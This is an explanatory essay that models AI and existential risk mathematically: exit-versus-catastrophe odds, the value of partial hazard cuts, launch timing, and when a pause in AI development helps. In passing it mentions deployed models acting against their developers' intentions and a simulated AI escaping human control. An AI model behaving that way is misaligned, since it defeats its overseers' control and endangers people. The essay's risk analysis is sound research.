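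Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion in general terms in the newer version of their paper, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite. That rate is still positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

The same passage distinguishes slowing down from stopping for good. A slowdown or temporary pause only postpones a dangerous experiment and its step hazard. A permanent ban would avoid that hazard because nobody would ever perform the experiment, but people would go on living with whatever state hazard remained.

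Policy can soften the effect of speed. In the 2024 version, once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ exceeds a threshold that is above 2 for standard values of γ. This result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates the shared kind of protection. Testing AI models looks more like equipping each laboratory, because evaluators have to examine each new model separately.

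### A single launch

Launch risk counts only once. If p is the chance that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and H is the hazard accumulated while waiting, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(-H) × (1 - p). A launch in 2040 has the same p as one in 2030 unless people have used the ten years to prepare, for instance by improving the system or finding out whether it is safe.

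Waiting still carries risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder models the tradeoff between a falling launch risk and the background chance of extinction from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. If the launch risk is 20 percent and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, launching at once gives an 80 percent chance of success. Waiting ten years and learning nothing lowers that to 79 percent, but if preparation halves the launch risk during those years, it rises to 89 percent.

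The background hazard may not stay that low. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time general AI first becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems just short of that level could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. With a hazard of 2 percent a year, the same ten-year wait would halve the risk of the launch itself but leave a 74 percent overall chance of success, which is worse than launching immediately.

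Bostrom also concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, because superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and releases. He treats it as one event to make the structure of the problem clearer, and expects the main considerations to apply in the gradual case too. But if each new generation of superintelligent AI brought its own danger, launch risk would become a series of step hazards, and surviving the first launch would remove much less of the total risk.

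### Matching the hazard to the danger

Models already deployed mainly create state hazard. Each month they are in use, they have more chances to act against their developers' intentions, and criminals have more chances to misuse them. The hazard also depends on how widely people use the models and what they allow the models to do, so a company can reduce it by withdrawing a model or limiting its access to other systems, without changing the pace of research.

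An untested training run is a step, because it may produce a model with properties nobody has seen before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare work at a frontier virology laboratory with building an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown. After the run, every month that the company operates the model adds state hazard, even if no customer ever uses it.

A first superintelligence is most clearly a launch risk if its release is hard to reverse and success would end most of the danger. Delay could help most in this case, provided that preparation works and the wait itself isn't too dangerous.

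Most proposals involve all three kinds of hazard at once, so an assessor needs a rough size for each. These questions help:

1. If every company stopped training tomorrow but kept running its existing models, how much danger would remain each month? This is the state hazard at today's level.
2. If the next three advances took twice as long and nobody learned anything from the delay, would each be any safer? If so, find out why. Overstretched evaluators are a reason to slow down, but hiring more of them might work as well.
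3. At which level of capability would the extra months fall? A year with today's models may be much safer than a year with models that can do most AI research.
4. Could people undo the release, or try again after a failure? If not, and if one success would make later releases safe, treat it as a launch. If each later system needs its own gamble, count each one as a step.
5. Do the safeguards depend on the date, on spending, or on having more capable AI? Laws and inspectors may need years whatever the pace. Tools that only a stronger model could build will arrive later if progress slows.
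6. What happens to the hazard at the end of the period? If it continues at the highest level, compare the options up to the same date as well as up to the same capability.

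## Calculating what a lower risk is worth when the danger can end

The futility argument leaves out the chance that the danger ends for good. If that could happen in any year, the value of a lower annual risk depends on how soon it tends to happen compared with catastrophe.

The simplest method is to calculate how likely a catastrophe is to happen before the danger ends. The mathematics is standard, but the yearly rates in the examples are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the rate of either event. The text names the source of any figure taken from a published model.

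### The odds that the exit comes first

Assume that catastrophe arrives at a constant hazard rate h, that the exit arrives at a constant exit rate g, and that their timings are independent. Whichever happens first rules out the other.

The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(-(g + h)t). For the exit to win in the short interval dt that follows, the race must still be open at t and the exit must arrive within the interval, which has a chance of g × dt. The chance of both is g × exp(-(g + h)t) × dt. Adding this up over all future times gives the chance P that the exit comes first:

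P = g/(g + h)

If the exit rate is g and the hazard rate is h, the chance that catastrophe comes before exit is h/(g + h), so the odds of survival are g to h. With an exit rate of 3 percent a year and a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 75 percent.

P depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving h raises it exactly as much as doubling g. A rule that slows both by the same proportion leaves P unchanged, although halving both rates doubles the average time until one of the two outcomes occurs. A measure that slows the search for an exit can still raise P if it cuts the hazard by a larger proportion. Starting from equal rates, a regulation that halves the hazard but slows the search by a fifth raises P from 50 to about 62 percent.

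In a passage quoted in *what is existential security*, Toby Ord describes two kinds of work that roughly match the two rates: reducing imminent risks, and building the institutions and capabilities that will keep later risks minimal. He suggests that people can do both in parallel. Halving h and doubling g together would change even odds in the race to four to one.

A constant exit rate has a precedent in research on biological risk. In Clancy's (2023) *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the dangerous period lasts only as long as the current "epistemic regime", roughly the period in which the model's assumptions hold, and that regime has a constant chance of ending each year. Clancy also discusses "racing to safety", an argument for faster science much like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In the race described here, speeding up improves the odds only if it raises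 g by a larger proportion than h.

### A base case with equal rates

Suppose both rates are 2 percent a year. The exit and the catastrophe are then equally likely to come first, so P is 50 percent. The first of them happens after 25 years on average, with a 50 percent chance that it happens within about 17 years.

| Measure | Chance that the exit comes first | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
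| None | 50% | 0 |
| One year of zero hazard, research continuing | 51.0% | 1.0 |
| Hazard halved for ten years | 54.3% | 4.3 |
| Ten years of zero hazard, research continuing | 59.1% | 9.1 |
| Ten years of zero hazard, research stopped | 50% | 0 |
| Hazard halved permanently | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| Exit rate doubled permanently | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| Danger ended now | 100% | 50 |

The permanent changes follow directly from the formula. With the hazard at 1 percent, P is 2/(2 + 1), or 66.7 percent.

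Calculating the effect of a temporary cut takes two steps. While the hazard is halved, the two rates add up to 3 percent a year, so the chance that the race ends within ten years is 1 - exp(-0.3), or 25.9 percent. Two-thirds of those endings are exits, which contributes 17.3 percentage points to the chance of an exit. In the other 74.1 percent of cases, the race is still open after ten years and the odds return to even, which contributes another 37.0 points. The total chance of an exit is 54.3 percent.

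If a measure lowers the hazard to h′ for T years, it delivers a fraction 1 - exp(-(g + h′)T) of the gain from making the same cut permanent. Halving the hazard for 10 years delivers 26 percent of the permanent gain, and halving it for 50 years delivers 78 percent. A safety rule is therefore worth nearly as much as a permanent one if it lasts about as long as the race.

With zero hazard for ten years, catastrophe can't happen in that time but the exit can, with a chance of 1 - exp(-0.2), or 18.1 percent. Half of the worlds in which it arrives would otherwise have ended in catastrophe, so the gain is 9.1 points. The formula for T years is

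gain = (1 - exp(-gT)) × h/(g + h)

A short safe period of T years is worth about g × T times the risk still ahead. In the base case, one safe year is worth 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point. Matching a permanent halving of the hazard would take about 20 safe years.

If a ten-year pause also stops research, it delays the risk of catastrophe without lowering it. Nobody can find a way to end the danger for good during the pause, and when it ends the race resumes where it left off. People still gain ten safe years.

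The result is worse if some hazard remains. Suppose existing models carry a hazard of 0.5 percent a year during the pause and all work towards an exit stops. The chance of surviving the pause is then about 95 percent, and P falls to 47.6 percent. The strictest kind of pause, which leaves no compute for safety research, could have this effect. To keep P from falling in this example, research would have to continue at a quarter of its normal pace, so that the exit rate equals the remaining hazard of 0.5 percent a year.

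### Why each further cut is worth more than the last

Ending the danger now would raise the chance of survival from g/(g + h) to 1. The full benefit is therefore h/(g + h), which is the whole of the risk still ahead. A measure that permanently cuts the hazard by a fraction f leaves a hazard of (1 - f)h and achieves a gain of

g/(g + (1 - f)h) - g/(g + h) = fgh/[(g + (1 - f)h)(g + h)]

Dividing this by the full benefit gives the share of the benefit that the partial measure obtains:

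share = fg/(g + (1 - f)h)

As f grows, the top of the fraction rises and the bottom falls, so the share rises faster than in proportion to f. In the base case, removing the hazard in four steps of half a percentage point each raises P from 50 percent to 57.1, 66.7, 80 and 100 percent, gains of 7.1, 9.5, 13.3 and 20 points.

The later steps in lowering the hazard are worth more because people are more likely to be alive to benefit from them. While the hazard is high, a long search for a way to end the danger usually ends in catastrophe, and lowering the hazard a little rarely changes that. Once it is low, people usually survive a long search, so the same reduction protects them for more years.

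The table shows the share of the full benefit that a permanent cut obtains at different exit rates.

| Exit rate | Chance of survival with no cut | Share from a 10% cut | Share from a 50% cut | Share from a 90% cut | Share from a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10h | 91% | 9% | 48% | 89% | 99% |
| g = h | 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| g = h/10 | 9% | 1% | 8% | 45% | 90% |
| g = h/100 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
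| g = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The benefit of cutting the hazard is nearly proportional to the size of the cut when the exit tends to come much sooner than catastrophe, but small cuts help very little when the exit is slow. At g = h/10, halving the hazard raises the chance of survival from 9 to 17 percent, while a 90 percent cut raises it to 50 percent.

These increasing returns are per unit of hazard removed, and the last unit may take far more effort to remove than the first. If each halving of the hazard instead takes the same effort, the returns rise and then diminish. Starting from a 9 percent chance of survival, six successive halvings raise it by about 8, 12, 16, 17, 15 and 10 percentage points. The largest gain from a halving, about 17 points, comes when the chance of survival is near 41 percent. A large cut may also be much less likely to succeed than a small one.

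Published forecasts of AI risk can help readers judge which row of the table applies. Gan cites risk levels ranging from 75 percent, in AI Futures Project's example, through 25 percent, from Samotsvety Forecasting, to medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These forecasts cover different periods and events, but suppose each were the total risk before an exit. Permanently halving the hazard would then cut a 75 percent risk to 60 percent, which is a fifth of the full benefit. It would cut a 25 percent risk to about 14 percent and a 10 percent risk to about 5 percent, which is more than two-fifths of the full benefit in both cases. People who think the danger is moderate therefore have good reason to value partial measures almost in proportion to their size, while those who think catastrophe is very likely have less reason to be satisfied with a small cut.

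### When no exit is coming

If g is zero, P is zero unless the hazard is removed completely, so the futility argument is right about eventual survival in this case. A partial measure can still delay a catastrophe, and the extra years may be valuable in themselves.

Over a long future, even a small reduction in cumulative risk requires an astronomical reduction in the risk per century, according to a forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. For example, if the danger never ends, the annual risk would have to stay below about 0.0005 percent for people to have a 1 percent chance of surviving a million years. Starting from 2 percent a year, they would have to cut the risk more than 4,000-fold.

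Partial measures achieve little if the exit rate is only slightly above zero. If the hazard is 2 percent a year and the exit rate is 0.02 percent, the chance of survival is about 1 percent, and halving the hazard raises it to about 2 percent. The exit rate must be at least one-eighth of the hazard rate for halving the hazard to provide a tenth of the benefit of eliminating it. For a 2 percent hazard, that is an exit rate of 0.25 percent a year, or an average wait of 400 years. The futility argument is therefore close to correct for anyone who expects a 2 percent yearly hazard and a wait of many centuries, even if the exit is certain to come eventually.

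### An exit on a fixed date

A constant exit rate makes the exit equally likely in every year that people reach. Some exits might be more predictable. If a programme of research and treaty-building were certain to finish after D years, the chance of surviving until then would be exp(-hD).

If the hazard is 2 percent a year and D is about 35 years, this chance is 50 percent. Halving the hazard for the whole period raises the chance to 71 percent, compared with 67 percent in the race with a constant exit rate. Halving it for only ten years raises the chance to 55 percent. A ten-year pause that cuts the hazard to zero raises the chance to 61 percent if work toward the exit continues. If the pause also stops that work, the exit comes ten years later and the chance stays at 50 percent.

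The difference is greater when the danger lasts longer. With an exit after 120 years, the chance of survival is about 9 percent, the same as in the race with g = h/10. But halving the hazard gives 23 percent of the full benefit, compared with 8 percent in the race, and a 90 percent cut gives 77 percent, compared with 45. A partial cut helps little if the exit takes several times longer than average, which can happen with a constant exit rate but not with a firm date.

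*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper about existential risk in general, illustrates why it matters when the danger ends with the example of a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life is likely to follow, spending heavily on safety makes sense, since halving the daily risk raises the chance of survival from 64 to 81 percent. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do. Even with the daily risk halved, the chance of survival is effectively zero.

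The same reasoning applies to the paper's model, which counts in centuries. In the model, humanity faces a 20 percent risk in each century of a perilous period and a 0.1 percent risk in each century afterward. An action cuts the risk in the present century alone by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, this cut is worth 16 extra centuries of human life at today's value. If the period lasts five centuries, the cut is worth about 8, and if it lasts twenty, less than half a century.

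### An exit that may not exist

There may be no reliable solution to alignment, as Yampolskiy argues. Let q be the chance that an exit exists, in which case it arrives at rate g. The chance of survival is q × g/(g + h). In the base case with q at 50 percent, this is 25 percent. Halving the hazard h raises it to 33 percent, a gain of about 8 points, which is half the gain when the exit is certain to exist.

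Doubt about whether an exit exists has a larger effect on the comparison with an all-or-nothing strategy. Suppose a permanent ban could end the danger even if alignment turned out to be impossible. Halving the hazard would then give only 11 percent of the ban's benefit, compared with 33 percent when an exit is certain to exist. Cutting the hazard by 90 percent would give 27 percent of the benefit instead of 82 percent.

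Averaging the survival chances under the two possible exit rates accounts for this doubt correctly and gives 25 percent. Averaging the exit rates themselves, 2 percent and zero, gives a rate of 1 percent and a survival chance of 33 percent, which is too high. A certain, modest exit rate is better than an even chance of a high one, because a quick exit in the lucky case doesn't improve survival in the unlucky one.

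Someone who starts with even odds that an exit exists should lower that estimate to about 27 percent after 50 years without an exit or a catastrophe. Their estimate of a partial measure's worth should also fall, unless research has made visible progress in the meantime.

*High risk, low reward* gives reasons to doubt exits in general. The paper examines the hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, and finds no detailed account of how this would reduce the risk enough. For instance, if all countries united, a large country that now considers only its own citizens would value reducing risk at most about twenty times more. Safety technology can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. But the paper deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, so its objections don't settle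 whether alignment research could produce an exit.

On the other side, a commenter on the forum post *the discount rate is not zero* argues that civilisation is probably more than 50 percent likely to reach a robustly safe state, for example one in which AI systems enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Its life expectancy would then be very long, since even a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years gives an expectation of half a billion years. According to the commenter, a pessimistic conclusion about the long-run future requires more than 99 percent confidence that civilisation will never reach such a state. This is a fair challenge to anyone who sets g to zero, although the commenter's own estimate is a judgement.

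### Uncertainty about the hazard

People disagree widely about hazard rates. In the existential risk forecasting tournament that Clancy uses, subject experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens about 140 times as high as the risk implied by the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting.

Suppose the exit rate is 2 percent and the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8 percent a year. The hazard still averages 2 percent, but the chance of survival is 91 percent in the safer case and 34 percent in the more dangerous one, for an average of 63 percent instead of 50. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore raises the overall chance of survival, while uncertainty about the exit rate lowers it.

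Halving the hazard in both cases raises the overall chance of survival from 63 to 73 percent. The gain is 11 points, compared with 17 when the hazard is known to be 2 percent. Most of the gain comes from the dangerous case, where the chance of survival rises by 17 points, compared with 4 in the safe case. Finding out which case is true would help people decide how much a safety rule is worth.

When the annual risk of catastrophe is uncertain, the chance of surviving a long period depends mostly on the lowest plausible risk. A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero* cites a similar result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate governs the average over the long run. If the danger never ends, a constant 2 percent annual risk makes surviving 500 years very unlikely. But if the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8 percent, which also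 averages 2 percent, the chance of surviving is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the safer case.

The same unknown facts may affect both rates. If alignment is easy, accidents are probably rarer and a solution probably comes sooner. Suppose two cases are equally likely: a hazard of 1 percent with an exit rate of 4 percent, or a hazard of 4 percent with an exit rate of 1 percent. The overall chance of survival is 50 percent, as in the base case, but halving the hazard now adds only 11 points. This is because survival is already likely if alignment is easy, and if it is hard, catastrophe often still comes before an exit.

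### An exit that leaves some danger behind

An alignment method might work well but not perfectly, or a treaty might greatly reduce the danger without removing it. If any constant hazard remains after the exit, the chance of surviving forever is zero again. The useful question is then how long people are likely to survive.

If the exit in the base case leaves a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the chance of reaching the exit and surviving to year 1,000 is about 45 percent. Halving the hazard before the exit raises this to 61 percent, so the partial measure keeps nearly all its value over that period. If the exit instead leaves a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is only about 19 percent. Halving the hazard before the exit raises this to 25 percent, while halving the hazard after it raises it to 31 percent. Over a long enough period, the hazard that remains after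 the exit matters more than the hazard before it.

The danger might also fade gradually, with no single event ending it. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* says indefinite survival is possible "if we make hazard decrease fast enough". In the earlier example of a 2 percent hazard that halves every ten years, the chance of surviving forever is 75 percent. This rises to 87 percent if the hazard starts at 1 percent, or if it starts at 2 percent but halves every five years, just as halving h is equivalent to doubling g.

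Gan tests two versions in which some hazard continues after AI matches the best human experts, then shrinks at a steady rate as safety research goes on. Gan adjusts each rule so that it causes a year's delay, and keeps the total risk without any rule at 75 percent.

| Rule | Danger ends when AI matches top experts | A quarter of the hazard comes later | All of the state hazard carries over, then fades |
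|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute for customers and safety research | 59 points | 60 points | 64 points |
| Risk cap | 11 points | 20 points | 52 points |

Each figure is the amount by which a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe. Both rules lower it more when the danger lasts longer, because some of the danger then comes after the delay, when the safety knowledge built up during the extra year already lowers the risk. This result depends on Gan's assumption that later research keeps reducing the hazard.

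### A simulated race between catastrophe and alignment

A modeller with a background in health economics built a more detailed model of the race between alignment research and catastrophe for an essay contest on AI risk held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The modeller started from a 2021 model by Carlsmith that multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to an AI catastrophe. A model of that form doesn't account for the possibility that researchers solve alignment before the last step happens.

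The new version simulates which of three events happens first: an AI escapes human control, a solution to alignment removes that danger completely, or an unrelated catastrophe occurs, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. It draws the time each step takes from a survey of the AI risk community that the modeller carried out in 2022. The simulation runs thousands of times and counts how often each event comes first.

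Accounting for timing lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only these dates, the solution would always come too late. But in about a fifth of the responses the solution came first, and the simulation weights those cases accordingly. Part of the drop is not reassuring, because in some runs a war or another disaster happened before the AI catastrophe could.

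The simulation also suggests that delay helps. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though the modeller doubted the model was good enough to support that figure. This gain is smaller than the 1 point per safe year in the base case, mainly because respondents saw much less risk ahead. With a 10 percent risk ahead and a 2 percent exit rate, the simple formula gives 0.2 points.

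The inputs are weak. The modeller admits to having no particular expertise in survey design and to asking some ambiguous questions, and counted respondents who gave no date for alignment as believing it impossible. The main version of the model treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero. In an exploratory version, a reliable test for misaligned AI could also prevent a catastrophe if it came early enough, and the estimated risk fell further. The modeller is also unsure whether alignment research is limited mainly by time or by money or expertise. If money or expertise is the main limit, extra years will raise the chance of an exit by less than they do in the simulation.

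## Working out what a delay is worth and when to take it

Delay helps only if people learn something during it, and waiting has its own dangers. A month of delay is worth taking when the safety knowledge gained in that month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard added by waiting. Applying this rule requires rough estimates of how fast research makes later AI safer, how dangerous later AI would be, and how dangerous it is to wait.

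### When to stop waiting for a safer launch

The rule is simplest for a single launch. In Binder's model, the launch risk falls over time while other threats pose a background hazard. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, where safety is the chance that the launch succeeds. If another year of work would raise that chance from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional improvement of 2.5 percent, waiting is right as long as the background hazard for that year is below about 2.5 percent.

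Suppose the launch risk p falls at a steady rate r, and the background hazard is b. A little more waiting raises the chance of success, 1 - p, at a rate of r × p. The condition for launching is then r × p/(1 - p) = b, which gives

p = b/(b + r)

If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to just under 1 percent. Starting from a 20 percent launch risk, that takes 29 years and raises the overall chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. With a background hazard of 2 percent a year, the best wait is only about two years and adds half a percentage point.

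| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait, background hazard 0.1% a year | Best wait, background hazard 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | None | None |
| 1% | 79 years | None |
| 10% | 29 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |

It is worth waiting longest when research makes slow but useful progress. If research achieves almost nothing, there is no reason to wait, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model that counts the remaining life-years of people alive today.

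Binder's condition also implies that sharing safety research can raise the total risk if the people who decide on the launch have more to fear from waiting than everyone else. A government that fears for its own survival, for example, faces a higher background hazard than humanity as a whole. If its hazard is 1 percent a year, it would accept a launch risk of nearly 9 percent, while humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent. If someone published a safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12 to 5 percent, the government might launch at once instead of waiting.

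A student on an AI safety course used similar reasoning in 2022 to ask when superintelligence should arrive. The student guessed that a launch that year would carry a 50 percent risk and that each year of alignment research would remove one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters together added only about 0.003 percent a year, so a long delay would clearly be worthwhile if those were the only other threats. But other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, added a much larger risk of about 8 percent over the century, which made a delay of many centuries unwise.

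A reviewer objected to the assumption that risk falls in a straight line, doubting that going from 50 to 49 percent would take about as long as going from 2 to 1 percent. The student replied that diminishing returns might be offset if the number of researchers grew and their work became more relevant as superintelligence approached, but conceded that diminishing returns might matter more than they did in the model.

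The objection greatly changes the answer. If the risk falls by the same amount each year, it reaches zero after 50 years. If each year instead removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year still removes one percentage point, but the risk is 18 percent after 50 years. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the best wait is 50 years on the first assumption and about 20 on the second.

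### The value of a month in Gan's model

Gan extends the rule from a single launch to a company whose AI becomes more dangerous month by month. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard rate at any moment is

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × exp(-S)

The part in brackets is still the sum of state and step hazard. The new term, S, is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

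During a pause the pace is zero, so only the state hazard remains. The value of the pause depends on three quantities:

- w is the hazard per month of standing still with the current model.
- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead if development continues.
- m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, and so roughly the fraction of later hazard that it removes.

A short pause adds w to the cumulative hazard for each month it lasts. It also removes about m × A from the hazard ahead. The net value of a month, v, is therefore

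v = mA - w

Binder's condition is the same rule applied to a launch. In this case, all the hazard ahead comes from the launch itself, w is the background hazard, and the best time to launch is when v falls to zero.

Gan illustrates the formula with an example from the AI Futures Project. In this example, the takeoff from automated coding to AI that beats top experts lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

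Three-quarters of that danger comes in the last three months, when the company covers the upper half of the capability range. Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, because compute keeps growing and better models speed up the research. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 on its last day. At that final rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

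Gan then calculates how productive safety research must be for a 12-month pause at the start to bring the total risk down to 40 percent. Each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which makes m about 0.086. Twelve months of research then multiply the later hazard by exp(-12 × 0.086), or 0.356, cutting it from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

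The first month of the pause removes hazard at a rate of 0.119 (0.086 × 1.386) and adds 0.002. It is therefore worth a reduction of 0.117 in cumulative hazard, which lowers the total risk from 75 to about 72 percent. Later months remove less hazard because the earlier ones have already removed part of it. A six-month pause would bring the risk to about 57 percent, twelve months to about 40 and two years to about 18, if research stayed equally productive throughout.

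### Why the value falls below zero

A pause is worth less the later it starts. The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause that begins at different points in the scenario. Safety research continues during the pause at its usual 5 percent of compute, and afterward the company resumes the path it would otherwise have followed.

| Pause starts in month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Removed per month (mA) | Added per month (w) | Value of a month (v) | Total risk with a 12-month pause |
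|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | -0.126 | 90% |

The value of a pause reaches zero at month 15.9. Before then, the hazard ahead shrinks only moderately, but the danger of pausing grows more than thirtyfold. After month 15.9, a pause raises the total risk, because the company spends the extra time with a very dangerous model and has little left to protect. A year-long pause in month 17 would raise the total risk from 75 to 90 percent.

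This date depends only slightly on how the company uses its compute during the pause. If the company moves the compute it used for capability research into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast. A month of pausing at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the compute goes to serving customers, Gan assumes that the company still learns at half its usual speed, because people learn from watching models in use. Pausing is then worthwhile until month 14.8.

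The formula also gives how productive safety research must be to justify a pause. For waiting to break even, research has to remove only 0.17 percent of later hazard each month at the start of the scenario, 1.4 percent by month 12, nearly 5 percent by month 15, and about 24 percent by month 17. An early pause is therefore justified even under very pessimistic assumptions about safety research, as long as the models of the time are as safe to live with as Gan assumes.

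### Inputs that nobody has measured

The inputs to this scenario are judgements rather than estimates. AI Futures Project gave the figures of 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent as illustrations, and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan added the steep rise in the hazard towards the end.

AI Futures Project offered the 40 percent figure for a risk cap, but Gan treats the cap as if it were a 12-month pause at the start, then sets the productivity of research so that the pause brings the risk to 40 percent. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an assumption of the scenario, not evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57 percent. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise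 the risk slightly, to just under 76 percent.

Gan's result about timing depends less on these numbers. It holds whenever the danger of the current model rises steeply while the productivity of research stays the same. Gan also reran the scenario with a 36-month takeoff instead of an 18-month one, and an immediate pause was still best when research stayed equally productive and its results kept their value.

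### What a delay costs customers

A pause also means lost services, which the formula for v leaves out. Gan measures this loss for a company that puts all its compute into safety research for some months, then follows its original development path later and with more protection. Because total compute has grown in the meantime, following that path takes a smaller share of it.

One version of this plan lasts a year and then puts all the spare compute into safety. If research is as productive as in the main scenario, this leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had from services over five years. They lose less under another version, which starts with seven and a half months of safety research and afterwards gives customers 39 percent of the compute. That version reduces their five-year value by 4.1 percent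 and leaves an 8 percent risk.

Customers still lose about half the value of their services over two years under the cheaper version. The five-year figure looks small mainly because services grow so fast after the takeoff that the early losses are a small share of the total. Gan does not convert lives or risk into service value, so readers have to decide whether six points of risk are worth the difference between the two plans.

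### The case for waiting until late

AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable late in the intelligence explosion, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and with governing the transition. It objects to a fixed limit on research compute partly because most of the added time would come at fairly low levels of capability. A well-run risk cap would let companies move quickly while it was safe and save the delay for later, when it is worth more. The group makes an exception for poor security. If rivals can easily steal a company's models or train their own on its outputs, more time at lower levels of capability may be better, because there is less worth taking.

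Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the future into phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves loosely defined. During this phase, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which designs will matter. Once an AGI system exists, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

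Bostrom supposes that the windfall is temporary, with very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace of Phase 1. After that, progress becomes very slow because researchers have solved the easier problems. He summarizes the best policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Across a wide range of starting risks, the best policy in his model includes a pause of some months or a few years, beginning when AGI becomes possible. In many cases, it also includes hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner.

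The pauses are short partly because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths from age and disease as a harm of waiting. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would see much less harm in waiting and would wait longer.

Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is but can test it. The true risk might be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 50 percent risk fails half its tests. The best launch date depends on the results, so the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. This flexibility is an advantage over any fixed-length pause, but the tests in the model can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

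A pause that comes too early can also use up political support. Bostrom worries that people would decide it had been pointless and refuse a later pause that would have done more good. The risk with a late pause is that whoever controls the launch will keep finding reasons to postpone it, especially if that is a single dominant body with no competition.

### The case for pausing early

An immediate pause does best in Gan's scenario because knowledge gained early protects every later model, and because waiting is least dangerous with early models. To test the case for a later pause fairly, Gan assumes that research becomes more productive as models improve and that early knowledge loses some of its value. The company pauses for 12 months, moves compute from capability research to safety, and then follows its original path.

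| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

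Tripling research productivity does not by itself justify delaying the pause, because the company would go through too much danger unprotected. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best start moves by two months, but the gain is negligible. Waiting makes a real difference only when both conditions hold, in which case the best pause starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause that starts at once.

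Even by that start, at month 9.2, the company has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range, because progress is slow at first. With a 36-month takeoff, the best start under the same combination is month 26.1, and waiting until then gains about six points instead of three.

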